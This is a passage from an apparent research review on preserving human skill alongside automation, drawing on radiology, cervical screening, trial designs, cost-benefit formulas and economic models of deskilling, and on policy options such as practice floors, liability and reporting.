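Even an employer that measured skill well could not tell whether unaided practice had preserved it. Gan and Gan propose a trial that could test this. It uses a staggered rollout, or stepped-wedge design, in which an organisation introduces a checking tool to its teams in random order until all of them have it. Researchers measure everyone's skill before the rollout and later switch the tool off for controlled tests. Throughout, they record how much people rely on the tool and how much practice and training they get.

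With 24 teams, for example, four might receive the tool every three months. After a year, some teams would have used it for many months, some would have just started and some would still be waiting. If unaided detection fell only in the teams that had the tool, a change of season or a general decline in effort could not easily explain the drop, though either might explain the drop in the Polish colonoscopy study.

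The analysis has to account for calendar time, because more teams have the tool in later months and anything else that changes over those months could look like the tool's effect. Teams that work closely together might also pick up each other's habits, so Gan and Gan would randomise clusters of teams instead of single teams.

In a separate random draw, researchers would assign some teams training to replace the practice that the tool had removed, such as human-only periods in perhaps one shift in 12. If unaided skill fell in the other teams but held steady in these, the practice would have worked. If it held steady in both groups, the task probably did not need the extra practice, at least over the length of the trial. If it fell equally in both, the practice was probably too little or of the wrong kind. Gan and Gan warn that equal hours of training may not produce equal learning, so researchers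 would also have to check whether people had improved on new cases.

A direct test of whether surprise builds skill could split the practising teams again, with half working unaided on a posted rota and half at random, unannounced times. It would need many more than 24 teams, because the timing of practice probably affects skill much less than whether teams practise at all.

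## Which cases should people handle themselves?

Software usually takes over the easy cases first, because engineers can automate those with the most confidence. People then handle fewer cases, and a larger share of them are difficult. An employer planning human-only periods has to decide whether staff should concentrate on practising the complex cases that the software already passes to them, or do a share of everything, including routine work that the software could do alone.

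### What the machine leaves behind

ChestLink, a program that reads chest X-rays, shows how automation changes the mix of work. It signs off the images in which it finds nothing abnormal and sends the rest to a radiologist, according to the vendor's description, Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. The program has European certification, but British law still requires a person to sign each report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*). Breast screening may be changing in the same way. According to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, the company Vara gained European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast screens without a radiologist.

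How much the mix of normal and abnormal X-rays changes depends on the software and the patients. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software set to catch more than 99 percent of abnormal X-rays recognised 28 to 67 percent of the normal ones. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British study of 82,761 X-rays, about 45 percent of which clinicians had called normal. With that mix, software that recognised 28 percent of the normal X-rays would clear 126 of every 1,000 X-rays, raising the abnormal share of the radiologists' list from 55 to 63 percent. Software that recognised 67 percent would clear about 300, raising the abnormal share to 79 percent.

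The list would change less at preventive check-ups, where 1 to 20 percent of images show disease, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. If 5 percent showed disease, even the software that recognised 67 percent of normal images would leave radiologists a list that was about 86 percent normal.

The remaining cases also take longer to read. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, AI tagged 56.7 percent of breast screens as normal, although radiologists still read them. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged screen and 67 seconds on each of the others. Removing the tagged screens would therefore cut the number of screens by 57 percent but the reading time by only about 43 percent, and the average screen would take nearly a third longer to read. Nash and colleagues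 worry that radiologists who read only the remaining screens will tire and make more mistakes, and suggest more frequent breaks.

### Hard cases or a full mix

The argument for practising on complex cases is that practice time is limited and experienced people learn little from routine cases. A radiologist who has read 50,000 normal chest X-rays will not learn much from another one. Research on case volume partly supports this. Hospitals that do more of a demanding operation generally have lower death rates for it, and the short-haul pilots who landed most often flew most accurately. But good surgeons also attract more referrals, so skill may explain some of the volume. These comparisons also count only how often people do a task, so they don't show whether people need to practise easy versions of it as well.

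Others think experts need the full mix of cases, because they recognise what is abnormal by comparing it with what is normal. Nash and colleagues argue that regularly seeing normal images keeps radiologists confident about calling an image normal. If nearly every image on the list shows disease, a radiologist may start to read a harmless shadow as disease too. Nash and colleagues suggest keeping a mixed list or adding some normal X-rays at random. Writing about AI agents, Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that people who deal only with unusual cases and failures lack the awareness that comes from routine work.

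Experiments on varied practice also support mixing cases. People who practise several kinds of problem in a mixed order usually do worse during the session, but better on a later test, than people who practise one kind at a time. This is probably because they have to work out what kind of problem each one is. A radiologist who sees only abnormal images gets no practice at the first step, deciding whether anything is wrong. But most of these experiments studied people learning something new, so they are weaker evidence about experts keeping a skill.

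The better choice depends partly on what the employer is preparing for. If the software keeps working and passes on only what it cannot handle, staff mainly need to be good at complex cases. If it fails for a day, they will have to get through hundreds of normal images quickly without overlooking the few that matter, and only a full mix of cases gives them practice at that.

Reading some of the normal images also lets radiologists check the AI. Once they stop seeing the images it clears, they can no longer notice its mistakes in the course of their work, so Nash and colleagues propose that they report a random selection of those images. A hospital that did this would also give its radiologists some routine practice.

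### Why people miss rare things

As in baggage screening, people miss a larger share of abnormal cases when nearly all cases are normal. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Only about 1 percent of the images showed cancer, and the 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic.

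The radiologists also raised more false alarms in the later session, on 27 percent of healthy cases compared with 20 percent in the clinic, though the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier laboratory work suggests that rarity mainly makes people less willing to call something abnormal and quicker to stop looking. The sensitivity index d′, which allows for false alarms, was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, but with so few cases this gap could be due to chance. The radiologists also knew the session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since people should try harder when they think the patients are real.

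This finding partly supports letting the machine take the normal cases, because radiologists should then miss fewer abnormalities in the rest. It also suggests that if an outage returned the normal images to radiologists who had grown used to finding something in most images, they might call back many healthy patients until they adjusted. Nobody in the study read mostly abnormal images long enough to show whether this happens.

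Practice cases don't need to have the same mix as real work. Evans and colleagues note that in the laboratory, a burst of images with many targets changes how people then search for rare ones. A few seeded cases at the start of a shift might therefore make a screener more alert, but this would need testing in a clinic.

English cervical-screening laboratories already take the effect into account. After one person has examined the slides, another can quickly recheck those that seemed normal. The first examination has removed about 90 percent of the abnormal slides, so the second person expects to find nothing. The national guidance for laboratories, *Cervical screening* (2025), also allows the quick check to come first, before any abnormal slides have been removed, and advises that people are then less likely to miss them.

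### Cervical screening after the switch to HPV testing

Screeners in the same laboratories have lost most of their routine cases to a machine. They used to examine cells from every woman's sample under a microscope (cytology). Laboratories now test each sample first for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus behind nearly all cervical cancers, and screeners examine only the samples that test positive. The HPV test is a chemical analysis and does not use AI, but it changes the mix of cases much as ChestLink does.

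Heudel, Crochet and Filori call the result "structural deskilling". They write that the switch reduced case volumes by 80 to 85 percent and the number of laboratories from 45 to 8. Both figures come from NHS Digital's *Appendix J*, part of the official statistics for 2019–20, which confirms that the work of 45 English laboratories moved to 8 sites that year. But the 80 to 85 percent was a forecast of how far the need for cytology might fall, based on pilot sites and studies abroad.

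The forecast was about right. The *Cervical Cytology Workforce Survey 2024* (Cropper, 2024) covered all 11 laboratories in England, Scotland and Wales. These laboratories had received about 3.84 million samples and made 548,224 slides, so screeners no longer looked at roughly 86 percent of samples.

The laboratory closures had started earlier. Public Health England's *PHE announces help for cervical screening laboratories* (2016) counted 59 laboratories in England, and 45 remained at the start of 2019–20. According to *Technological advances*, Wales had gone from 13 laboratories to four by about 2013, well before HPV testing became the first test.

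The slides that remain are much more likely to be abnormal. When staff in the English pilot read every woman's slide, they referred 3.6 percent of women for further examination. About a third of slides from women with a positive HPV test were abnormal, according to an earlier implementation guide, also called *Cervical screening*. Senior staff check and report abnormal slides, so the guide forecast that the programme would need fewer screeners but just as much senior work in the first few years.

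*Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening* (Rebolj, Mathews and colleagues, 2022) compared 931,539 women whose slides staff read before any HPV result with 403,269 whose slides staff read only after a positive test. In the second group, the odds were 16 percent higher for a referral for abnormal cells and 17 percent higher for finding serious precancerous changes. The share of referrals that proved serious stayed about the same or rose slightly, so the extra referrals were not just false alarms.

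That is reassuring, but the same staff handled both groups during the pilot and still saw plenty of normal slides, so the pilot cannot show how well someone reads slides after five years of seeing only HPV-positive ones.

The minimum number of slides each screener must read has also fallen. It was 3,000 a year, according to *Considerations to inform minimum slide numbers to maintain cytology triage screening competencies* (Nuttall, 2022), and the 2025 guidance requires 1,500. Under the old system, 3,000 slides would have included roughly 110 abnormal enough for referral. Among 1,500 HPV-positive slides, about 500 are abnormal and 1,000 are normal. A screener who reads only the minimum therefore now sees several times as many abnormal slides as before and about a third as many normal ones. Whether this is better practice depends on whether skill comes mainly from seeing disease or from seeing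 healthy cells.

A floor like this gives a service a reason to merge laboratories. England examined 3.2 million samples in 2014–15, and 14 percent of that is about 450,000 slides. Forty-five laboratories would have 10,000 each, enough for only six screeners at the new floor and three at the old one. Eight laboratories would have about 56,000 each, enough for 37 at the new floor.

Mergers also have drawbacks. Before the switch was complete, laboratories had trouble keeping and recruiting screeners because staff could see that the work was going. Women waited longer for results from 2016–17 onwards. The British Association for Cytopathology's *Calling all cytology screeners* later carried an appeal for screeners to retrain for breast screening. One respondent to Cropper's survey said that there was no longer a pool of senior staff to recruit from and that people were not relocating.

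These figures show a profession with fewer people and fewer places to learn. They don't measure whether individual screeners became less skilled, which is the problem that human-only periods address. The decline is less worrying because HPV testing misses less disease than the work it replaced, according to the 2025 guidance. The guidance also advises laboratories to prepare for breakdowns with duplicate equipment and arrangements to send work elsewhere.

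### Sharing out the complex cases

Suppose a department handles 5,000 cases a quarter, of which 2 percent, or 100, are complex. If its 20 operators share the complex cases equally, each gets five. If five of them specialize and take all the complex cases, each specialist gets 20. The department could also give every operator five complex cases and have the specialists review the 75 handled by the other 15.

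| | Shared equally | Specialists only | Shared, with specialist review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases for each of the five specialists | 5 | 20 | 5, plus 15 reviews |
| Cases for each of the other 15 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Operators with recent practice | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Cases that occupy two people | 0 | 0 | 75 |

Specialists get the most practice with complex cases. A specialist who handles 20 a quarter sees one every four or five days, while an operator who handles five sees one every two and a half weeks. If there are ten equally common kinds of complex case, the specialist sees each kind twice a quarter and the other operator sees it about twice a year. A manager could give each operator only one or two kinds, but they would then be little use for the rest.

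Sharing complex cases among all operators gives better cover than leaving them to specialists. A control room that never closes has 21 eight-hour shifts a week. Five specialists working five shifts each would cover 25, but holidays, study leave and average sickness reduce that to about 21 if each person works 44 weeks a year, as the English cervical guidance assumes. Even a perfect rota would then put only one specialist on each shift, with nobody to spare. Twenty operators sharing the cases would provide about four people per shift, all with some recent experience of complex cases.

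Fairness depends on how long the cases take. If a complex case takes ten times as long as a routine one and everyone handles 250 cases a quarter, a specialist with 20 complex cases does 72 percent more work than a colleague with none. The department could even this out by cutting the specialists' routine cases from 230 to 95, but they would then see far fewer normal cases. Staff may also disagree about which share is unfair, because complex cases can be tiring and stressful but can lead to promotion.

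The review arrangement keeps most of the depth and the cover, but it takes a second person's time on 75 cases. The operator should reach a conclusion before the specialist says anything, or the operator may learn little from the case. For the specialist, reviewing 15 cases is probably weaker practice than handling 15 cases.

However it shares the work, the department should count the complex cases each operator handles rather than the shifts. If these cases go to whoever is free, there is roughly an even chance that at least one of the 20 operators will get no more than one over a quarter. Giving the next case to the person who has had the fewest avoids this.

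A minimum number of cases per person can help decide how many people should be on the rota. The English guidance sets a laboratory's maximum number of screeners at its yearly slides divided by 1,500. The department here has 400 complex cases a year. If each person needs at least 20, all 20 operators can take part, but if each needs 40, only ten can, and if each needs 80, only five. The answer depends on the minimum, and nobody has established one for most kinds of complex case. Even the cytology minimum was halved after the work became scarcer, which suggests that such minimums partly reflect how much work is available.

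Both Nash and colleagues and Tomašev and colleagues propose ways of sharing out cases, but they don't test whether these preserve skill. Gan and Gan looked for this kind of test, such as a trial of rotation that measured unaided skill, and found none. The comparison of short-haul and long-haul pilots is about the closest evidence, and it concerns how often people practise, not which cases they get. For now, cover during absence and fairness are stronger reasons for rotation than preserving skill, and a department can check both from its own rota.

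### Cases for trainees

Trainees need different cases from experienced staff. In *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues describe medical training as supervised work that gradually becomes more difficult and more independent. Their term "upskilling inhibition" covers never-skilling, in which people fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Beginners would normally start with the easy cases that software handles best, so a trainee who joins after automation may meet hard cases first.

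An employer can give some of the easy cases back to people. Nash and colleagues suggest that trainee radiologists read teaching lists of normal X-rays, or give a second report on images the AI has called normal. They note that recognising a normal image with confidence is sometimes harder than spotting disease. Tomašev and colleagues propose that software track each junior person's progress and send them tasks just beyond what they can already do. AI could supply templates or do part of the task at first, then help less as the person improves.

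Someone other than the trainee should judge which cases are suitable. *AI as Teammate* cites a study in which 157 first-year medical students worked through simulated patients, and 95 to 98 percent overestimated their own performance. Students who picked their own cases would probably pick some that were too hard, or give the AI work they couldn't check.

Senior staff may also keep the most instructive cases because they are quicker, the patient is safer with them, and they need the practice themselves if complex cases are scarce. If four trainees each need ten of the department's 100 complex cases, the 20 operators are left with three each instead of five. The department could reserve those 40 cases for trainees and have an operator supervise each one, which would also give the operator some practice.

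A shortage of supervisors then limits training. Nine of the 11 laboratories in Cropper's survey train doctors in the first two years of their specialty, and four reported too little capacity to train. The laboratories also needed 16 more people to report abnormal slides at consultant level. Of the 42 consultant scientists who did that work, 14 were due to retire within two years, so the daily workload may leave the people best able to teach trainees with less time to do so.

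## What unaided work costs and who pays

Radiologists read fewer scans when they work without AI or supervise a trainee who does. The hospital has to accept the lower output or pay more people to make up the difference, and patients whose scans are read without AI may get worse results. Unaided practice is worth these drawbacks only if it prevents enough harm elsewhere, mainly when the automation fails. The people who decide how much practice to allow often bear little of that harm.

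### Lost output and extra staff

David Martin, of the consultancy BCG, suggests that employees work without AI for one week every quarter, according to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026). Those four weeks are about 8 percent of the year, and the share of output lost grows as the automation improves. If AI lets someone do 25 percent more work, they produce a fifth less in each week without it, which reduces their output for the year by about 1.5 percent. If AI doubles their output, the reduction is nearly 4 percent.

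The Swedish breast-screening trial gives a better idea of the staffing cost of unaided work. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, software decided whether each image needed one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. Interim results covered about 40,000 women in each group. Radiologists made 83,231 readings without AI and 46,345 with it, a 44 percent reduction, ONS Voice reports.

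If a service that used AI for everyone went back to ordinary double reading for a tenth of the women, it would need about 8 percent more readings, or roughly 9,200 more for every 100,000 women. At 50 seconds each, close to the average in the German study of AI in breast screening, that is about 130 hours, or just over three weeks of one radiologist's time. This is not much time, but screening programmes already lack radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A service that can't hire anyone would have to make women wait longer.

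### Cancers missed during unaided screening

The full results of the Swedish trial show that screening without AI might miss more of women's cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with AI or to double reading without it. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. The trial counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it before the next screening round, or within two years of the woman's last one. Both groups had the same rate of false alarms.

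Out of 1,000 cancers, screening with AI would find 805. If a tenth of the screening were done without AI, the program would find 80.5 percent of 900 cancers and 73.8 percent of the other 100, or about 798 in all. That is 6.7 fewer per 1,000 cancers, not per 1,000 women screened.

This calculation assumes that the tenth of women whose images are read without AI are as likely as the others to have cancer, and that each of their images has two readers, as in the trial. It also assumes that the radiologists read as well without AI as those in the trial did, and that practising without AI doesn't affect how well they read with it. Even if all of this holds, chance variation in the trial means the loss could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 per 1,000 cancers.

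Few women who attend screening have cancer, so 1,000 cancers correspond to between 125,000 and 150,000 women screened. If 100,000 women are screened, a tenth of them without AI, the loss is therefore about five cancers.

The loss is larger when measured by cancers found per woman screened. Gommers and colleagues' figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, so screening 10,000 women unaided would miss about 14 cancers that screening with AI would find. The two estimates differ because doctors diagnosed more cancers in total in the AI group, about 8.0 per 1,000 women against 6.7. More women in that group may have had cancer by chance, or AI may have found cancers that would otherwise have appeared more than two years later or never. Missing a slow-growing cancer until the next round does less harm than missing a fast-growing one, and missing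 a cancer that would never have caused trouble does no harm.

Cancers that appear between screening rounds are a better guide to serious harm, and on this measure the groups were closer. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it is real, screening 10,000 women unaided would lead to about two more of these cancers. So the loss per 10,000 women is between two and 14 cancers, depending on which cancers one counts.

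Much of this loss is avoidable in breast screening because the images can wait. Radiologists could read a tenth of them unaided, and the clinic could then run the AI on the same images before sending out any results. The women would lose little, but the clinic would need more reading time. Staff can't redo a colonoscopy with AI unless the patient comes back for another one, and they can't redo their response to an emergency. In such work, practising unaided on real cases means that somebody has to accept a slightly worse result.

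### Who may fairly bear the loss

Asking people to bear this loss is easiest to justify when they also stand to gain from the unaided work. A woman screened every two years for 20 years has ten appointments. If a tenth of all appointments are randomly chosen to be unaided, she has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one, as does every other woman on that schedule. Any of them could have an appointment on the day the AI fails, so each accepts a small risk in return for some protection against that failure.

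That argument does not work for a patient who needs a stroke scan once in his life. If his scan falls in a human-only period, he takes the risk and other people get the benefit. A hospital needs a stronger reason to use such patients for practice, and should first look for ways of practising that don't involve them, such as reading old scans.

Choosing low-risk patients reduces the total harm, but it repeatedly burdens the same group and gives clinicians easier practice than their normal work. Choosing patients for convenience would be worse. If a hospital group held all its human-only sessions at one clinic in a poor district, the people there would bear all the harm so that patients everywhere else could be safer. Letting patients decline helps only if those who accept feel free to refuse.

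Aviation avoids part of this problem because a captain who misjudges when to disconnect the autopilot shares the danger with the passengers. A hospital manager who schedules an unaided clinic doesn't share the patients' risk. But the hospital keeps the money that automation saves, and it could reasonably spend some of that on a second reader or a later AI check before asking patients to accept a worse service.

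### When practice pays for itself

Practice is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm or expense it causes. Ignoring everything except failures of the automation, that means:

p × H × r > C

Here p is the share of the work that staff have to do unaided because the automation has failed, and H is the harm that would result if out-of-practice staff did all the work unaided. C is the cost of practice, and r is the share of H that practice would prevent. The cost of practice equals the harm it prevents when p = C ÷ (H × r).

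Take breast screening as an example, and measure harm in missed cancers. Practising on a tenth of the work leads to 6.7 more missed cancers per 1,000, so C is 6.7. Suppose that in an outage, the detection rate of radiologists who never practised would be six percentage points lower than that of those who did, about the size of the fall in the Polish colonoscopy clinics. They would miss 322 cancers per 1,000 instead of 262. H is then 322, and practice prevents 60 of those misses, so r is 19 percent. The break-even value of p is 6.7 ÷ 60, or about 11 percent, which means the AI would have to be out of action for about 40 days a year for practice to prevent as many misses as it causes.

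Few hospitals would keep software that failed so often. The Norwegian trial also suggests that the loss for experienced doctors would be smaller than six points, which would raise the break-even point further. On these figures, a clinic should not examine a tenth of its patients without AI only to prepare for outages.

The answer changes if radiologists need less practice. If reading one image in 100 unaided were enough to keep their skill, they would miss only 0.67 more cancers per 1,000, and four days of outage a year would justify the practice. The answer also changes if practice makes people better at working with the AI. If reading a tenth of the images unaided raised sensitivity in the other nine-tenths from 80.5 to about 81.2 percent, the extra cancers found would offset those missed during practice, even if the AI never failed. No trial appears to have measured this effect, although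 it could matter more than anything that happens in an outage.

The calculation is very different for airlines. Serious failures are rare, but H may include everyone on board, and flying by hand on a quiet approach has very little downside. However, p is hard to estimate. A company whose automation has run for five years without a serious failure can't tell from its own records whether to expect one every ten years or every hundred. With a tenfold range in p, the formula may not give a clear answer.

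### Why better automation leaves a weaker reserve

The organisation in Gan and Gan's model chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost, including the harm from errors that neither its staff nor its automated checker catches. In the main illustration it bears all of that harm, so it gains nothing by shifting losses to others. The figures below are model outputs, not measurements.

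| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught five periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100 percent | 86.8 percent | 75.0 percent | 77.1 percent |
| Middle | 31 percent | 91.1 percent | 50.0 percent | 69.7 percent |
| Best | None | 99.3 percent | 21.5 percent | 62.6 percent |

The organisation with the best checker drops routine practice because extra skill now adds little. Its staff have little training, but one more unit of skill on the model's scale would only raise the share of errors they catch from 99.3 to 99.5 percent. With the weakest checker, the same staff would go from 53 to about 64 percent. The gain would also be much larger during a failure, from 21 to 37 percent, but failures affect only a fifth of periods in the illustration, and the organisation can start retraining as soon as one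 begins.

Averaged over good periods and bad, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the one with the weakest checker misses 15.0 percent. During failures, the first misses 41.3 percent and the second 23.0 percent. Buying the best checker and letting skill fall therefore makes sense for an organisation that cares only about its average, but one that must never perform badly, such as an air traffic control centre, needs a different rule.

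Gan and Gan consider a detection floor, a rule that staff must always be able to catch at least half of all errors without the checker. The floor adds nothing to costs at the organisations with the weakest and middle checkers, because they already keep enough skill. It adds about 15 percent at the organisation with the best checker, but the total cost there is still about a third lower than with the middle checker and no floor. If real organisations were similar, a regulator could require a floor and better automation would still be worth buying.

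A floor also means that nobody has to estimate how often failures will happen. But the organisation can meet part of the requirement without more practice, by telling staff to be more suspicious during a failure. If staff with the best checker accept false alarms on 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, they catch 50.6 percent of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5 percent. They also hold up four times as much sound work, which a software company might tolerate for a week but an emergency department probably could not.

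### The reserve needed at the start of a failure

Staff also need more than the required level of skill when a failure begins, because retraining takes time. In Gan and Gan's example, skill falls by 10 percent each period and new training first takes effect after four periods. Staff who start at exactly the required level, set at 1, would fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training had any effect.

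If an organisation loses 10 percent of its skill each period, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372, to still have the required 1 after three periods. In general, the starting reserve is the requirement divided by q raised to the power L − 1, where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before training counts. Over the same three periods, the organisation would need a reserve of 1.06 if skill fell by 2 percent a period and 1.95 if it fell by 20 percent.

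Skill here means the amount of evidence staff add, measured on a scale based on d′ squared, so 37 percent more skill does not mean catching 37 percent more errors. If staff were required to catch half of all errors, they would have to catch about 60 percent on the day the checker failed.

The reserve can be smaller if enough trainees are already due to qualify. A plan that relies only on retraining people if the system goes down provides no protection for the first four periods, when most of the damage may occur.

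### Why a well-informed manager may still cut practice

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a single worker instead of an organisation. In the model, someone decides how much of the work AI does. Using AI raises output at once but slowly reduces the worker's skill. If AI does half of the work, the worker's skill eventually settles at half of its potential.

Even a decision-maker who foresees all this may accept lower skill. If a tool helps beginners and experts equally, the model's other parameters have middling values, and the decision-maker discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the best choice is to let AI do an eighth of the work. Output rises by about 11 percent at first, then declines as skill fades. It drops below its original level after about seven years and ends up about 1.6 percent lower. The choice is rational because, at that discount rate, the early gains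 outweigh the small permanent loss. Warning people about skill loss may therefore not change what they do.

The choice of how much work to give AI harms the worker when someone with a shorter horizon makes it. In another of Caosun and Aral's examples, a worker planning a ten-year career would give AI 14 percent of the work and keep 86 percent of their potential skill. A manager who expects to stay for three years would give it 26 percent, and the worker's skill would settle at 75 percent. The manager benefits from the higher output and leaves before the loss shows, while the worker takes the lower skill to the next job. If the worker stopped using AI, regaining half of the lost skill would take about 2.3 years.

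Quarterly targets have the same effect as a short stay. They measure the cases a team doesn't finish during a human-only morning, but not the skill the team keeps. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the argument to whole organisations. In its model, the wage bill shows the same attractive savings whether or not the organisation is still training replacements for its experts. The paper concludes that managers choose this trap because "the account in which it would appear does not exist".

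Much of what these models show is built into their assumptions. In Caosun and Aral's model, using AI always reduces skill, which rules out tools that teach, such as the one whose call-centre users stayed faster even during outages. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) similarly assumes that AI help simply replaces a worker's own effort. It finds that output can then fall as the help increases, but not if skill hardly fades. Whether a real workplace is in the trap therefore depends on how fast its workers lose skill, which few employers have measured.

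Employers have another reason to spend too little when other people bear part of the harm. A hospital pays for the radiologist's extra hours, but the patient bears most of the harm from a late diagnosis. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation with the middle checker that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it. When the checker fails, staff at the first organisation catch 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent.

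### Which workers a firm keeps in practice

Trained staff can also leave. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that a competitive firm can't recover the cost of general training, because trained workers can earn more anywhere and the firm must match that pay or lose them. Skill at reading scans or fixing software unaided is general in this sense, so a firm that pays for its staff to practice may lose them to rivals.

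*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) examines which workers a firm would choose to keep involved. In the paper's model, the AI does the job better than the worker when the AI is working, so involving the worker lowers output today. But that involvement builds skill that the firm needs when the AI fails.

If workers can't move to another firm, the firm gives the most unaided work to its least skilled people. They have the most to learn, so each hour of practice adds more skill and comes with a smaller wage rise. The firm trains them until they can cope with a failure, then stops. It lets its better workers' skills fade as long as they stay above that level. This approach is sensible for routine work during an outage but suits complex cases less well, since a department may need one excellent diagnostician more than ten adequate ones.

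The pattern can reverse when workers are free to change firms. In the model, all firms pay the same market wage for a given level of skill, so they compete by offering jobs that build it. A firm has most reason to involve workers whose skill is just below the AI's. Letting them do the work reduces output only slightly because they are nearly as good as the AI, and a small gain in skill is worth more to them in the labour market. Beginners may therefore get no practice, even though they need it most.

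Mobility doesn't always increase practice. Singh and colleagues find that when workers care little about what a job will teach them, firms provide no more practice than they would if nobody could leave, and often less, as Becker would have predicted. In one of their examples, two identical firms make opposite choices. The first fully involves its workers. The second doesn't involve its workers at all, so it trains nobody, but it benefits from skilled people who later move over from the first. The second firm earns 7.732 per worker, under 4 percent more than the first firm's 7.465.

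More reliable automation makes the problem worse. The firm needs the skill less often, and workers need more deliberate involvement to keep it because failures give them less practice. With one set of values that Singh and colleagues use for learning and forgetting, workers keep their skill if about 57 percent of the work goes through them when the AI fails 45 percent of the time, but they need about 86 percent when it fails 10 percent of the time. These percentages are illustrative, but Bainbridge described the same pattern in 1983.

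### What executives say

One survey is often cited as evidence that companies are already losing skills. Singh and colleagues cite it for the claim that about half of business leaders observe deskilling, and The News International reports that half of "more than 70" top executives say critical skills are eroding. Both figures come from Goel, Martin and Kaffe's article *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, which BCG published on 17 June 2026.

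The article describes a study of 70 senior executives in several industries, so "half" means about 35 people. More than 60 percent expected deskilling to be a material threat within three to five years. The executives gave their impressions of their own organisations, and nobody tested the staff. Goel and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 70, and BCG sells advice on managing such problems. The survey is therefore weak evidence that skills have declined.

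It is better evidence about what companies are doing, since executives should know whether they have a plan. Only one company in ten had an organisation-wide strategy or had started targeted initiatives, and a third had never explicitly discussed the subject. That fits the idea that managers have little incentive to act, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they don't know what would work, which would be reasonable given how little research there is.

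BCG describes two employers that have staff do some work without AI. An Indian bank holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of every month, with case studies and design exercises. At Shell, junior staff must frame a problem and produce a first analysis before they use AI to refine it. BCG reports that early results at Shell include better questions and clearer reasons for decisions, but it gives no figures. The bank's session takes staff away from their ordinary work but doesn't worsen service to customers, so the only loss is output.

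### Floors, liability and reporting

An industry-wide minimum practice requirement addresses the problem of staff leaving, because if every hospital must keep its radiologists in practice, none can save money by hiring people others have trained. Making practice a legal requirement also protects it from managers who would cut it to meet quarterly targets.

The weakness of a required minimum of unaided work is that regulators tend to count what is easy to count. The existing rules for pilots and reactor operators count landings and shifts, which people can complete with most of the automation on. Gan and Gan suggest keeping the structure of the reactor rules but changing what they measure. Staff would do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take a regular unaided test, and return under supervision if they fell short. The minimum would depend on how many errors they must be able to catch,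 not on a number of hours that seemed reasonable. This would require less unaided work from employers whose staff keep their skill easily, and employers whose work can safely stop might need no minimum.

Liability makes an organisation pay for the harm it causes others. In Gan and Gan's illustration, staff with the middle checker can catch more than twice as much when it fails if their organisation pays for all of the harm rather than 30 percent of it. But full liability doesn't guarantee readiness, since the organisation with the best checker already bears all the harm and its staff catch only 21.5 percent.

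Liability could also discourage hospitals from having doctors practice without AI. If a doctor misses a cancer during a human-only session, the patient can point to the decision to switch the AI off. That is much easier than proving that a doctor who missed a cancer during an outage would have caught it with more practice. A cautious hospital lawyer might therefore advise against any human-only sessions. Courts or lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting hospitals that follow an approved practice scheme, with suitable patients and a second check.

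Reporting unaided performance beside output is the cheapest of the three. A manager who sees that a team catches 99 percent of errors with the checker and 21 percent without it knows how much the team depends on the checker. Testing people on old cases puts no patient at risk, though the tests have to be large. Caosun and Aral would go further and tie part of managers' pay to how their staff's skills develop over several years, with payment delayed or recovered if those skills decline. This would give a manager who plans to leave after three years a reason to care about the staff's skills in the seventh year.

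People may start working for the score, as they do with any measure that affects their pay. They could rehearse the test cases or move weak colleagues off the team before the test. BCG calls changes to performance systems the hardest and least used remedy. When Salesforce introduced new evaluation frameworks alongside new technology, staff became anxious and their performance suffered. An employer could begin by publishing only team averages and not linking pay to the scores until it trusts the test.

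Reporting alone won't persuade a manager whose bonus still depends on this quarter's output, but it makes floors and liability work better. A regulator can't set a sensible floor without knowing how well people perform unaided, and a court can't easily decide whether an employer let skills lapse if nobody recorded them. The first results might also show that some teams have lost no skill, and their employers could then stop paying for practice they don't need.
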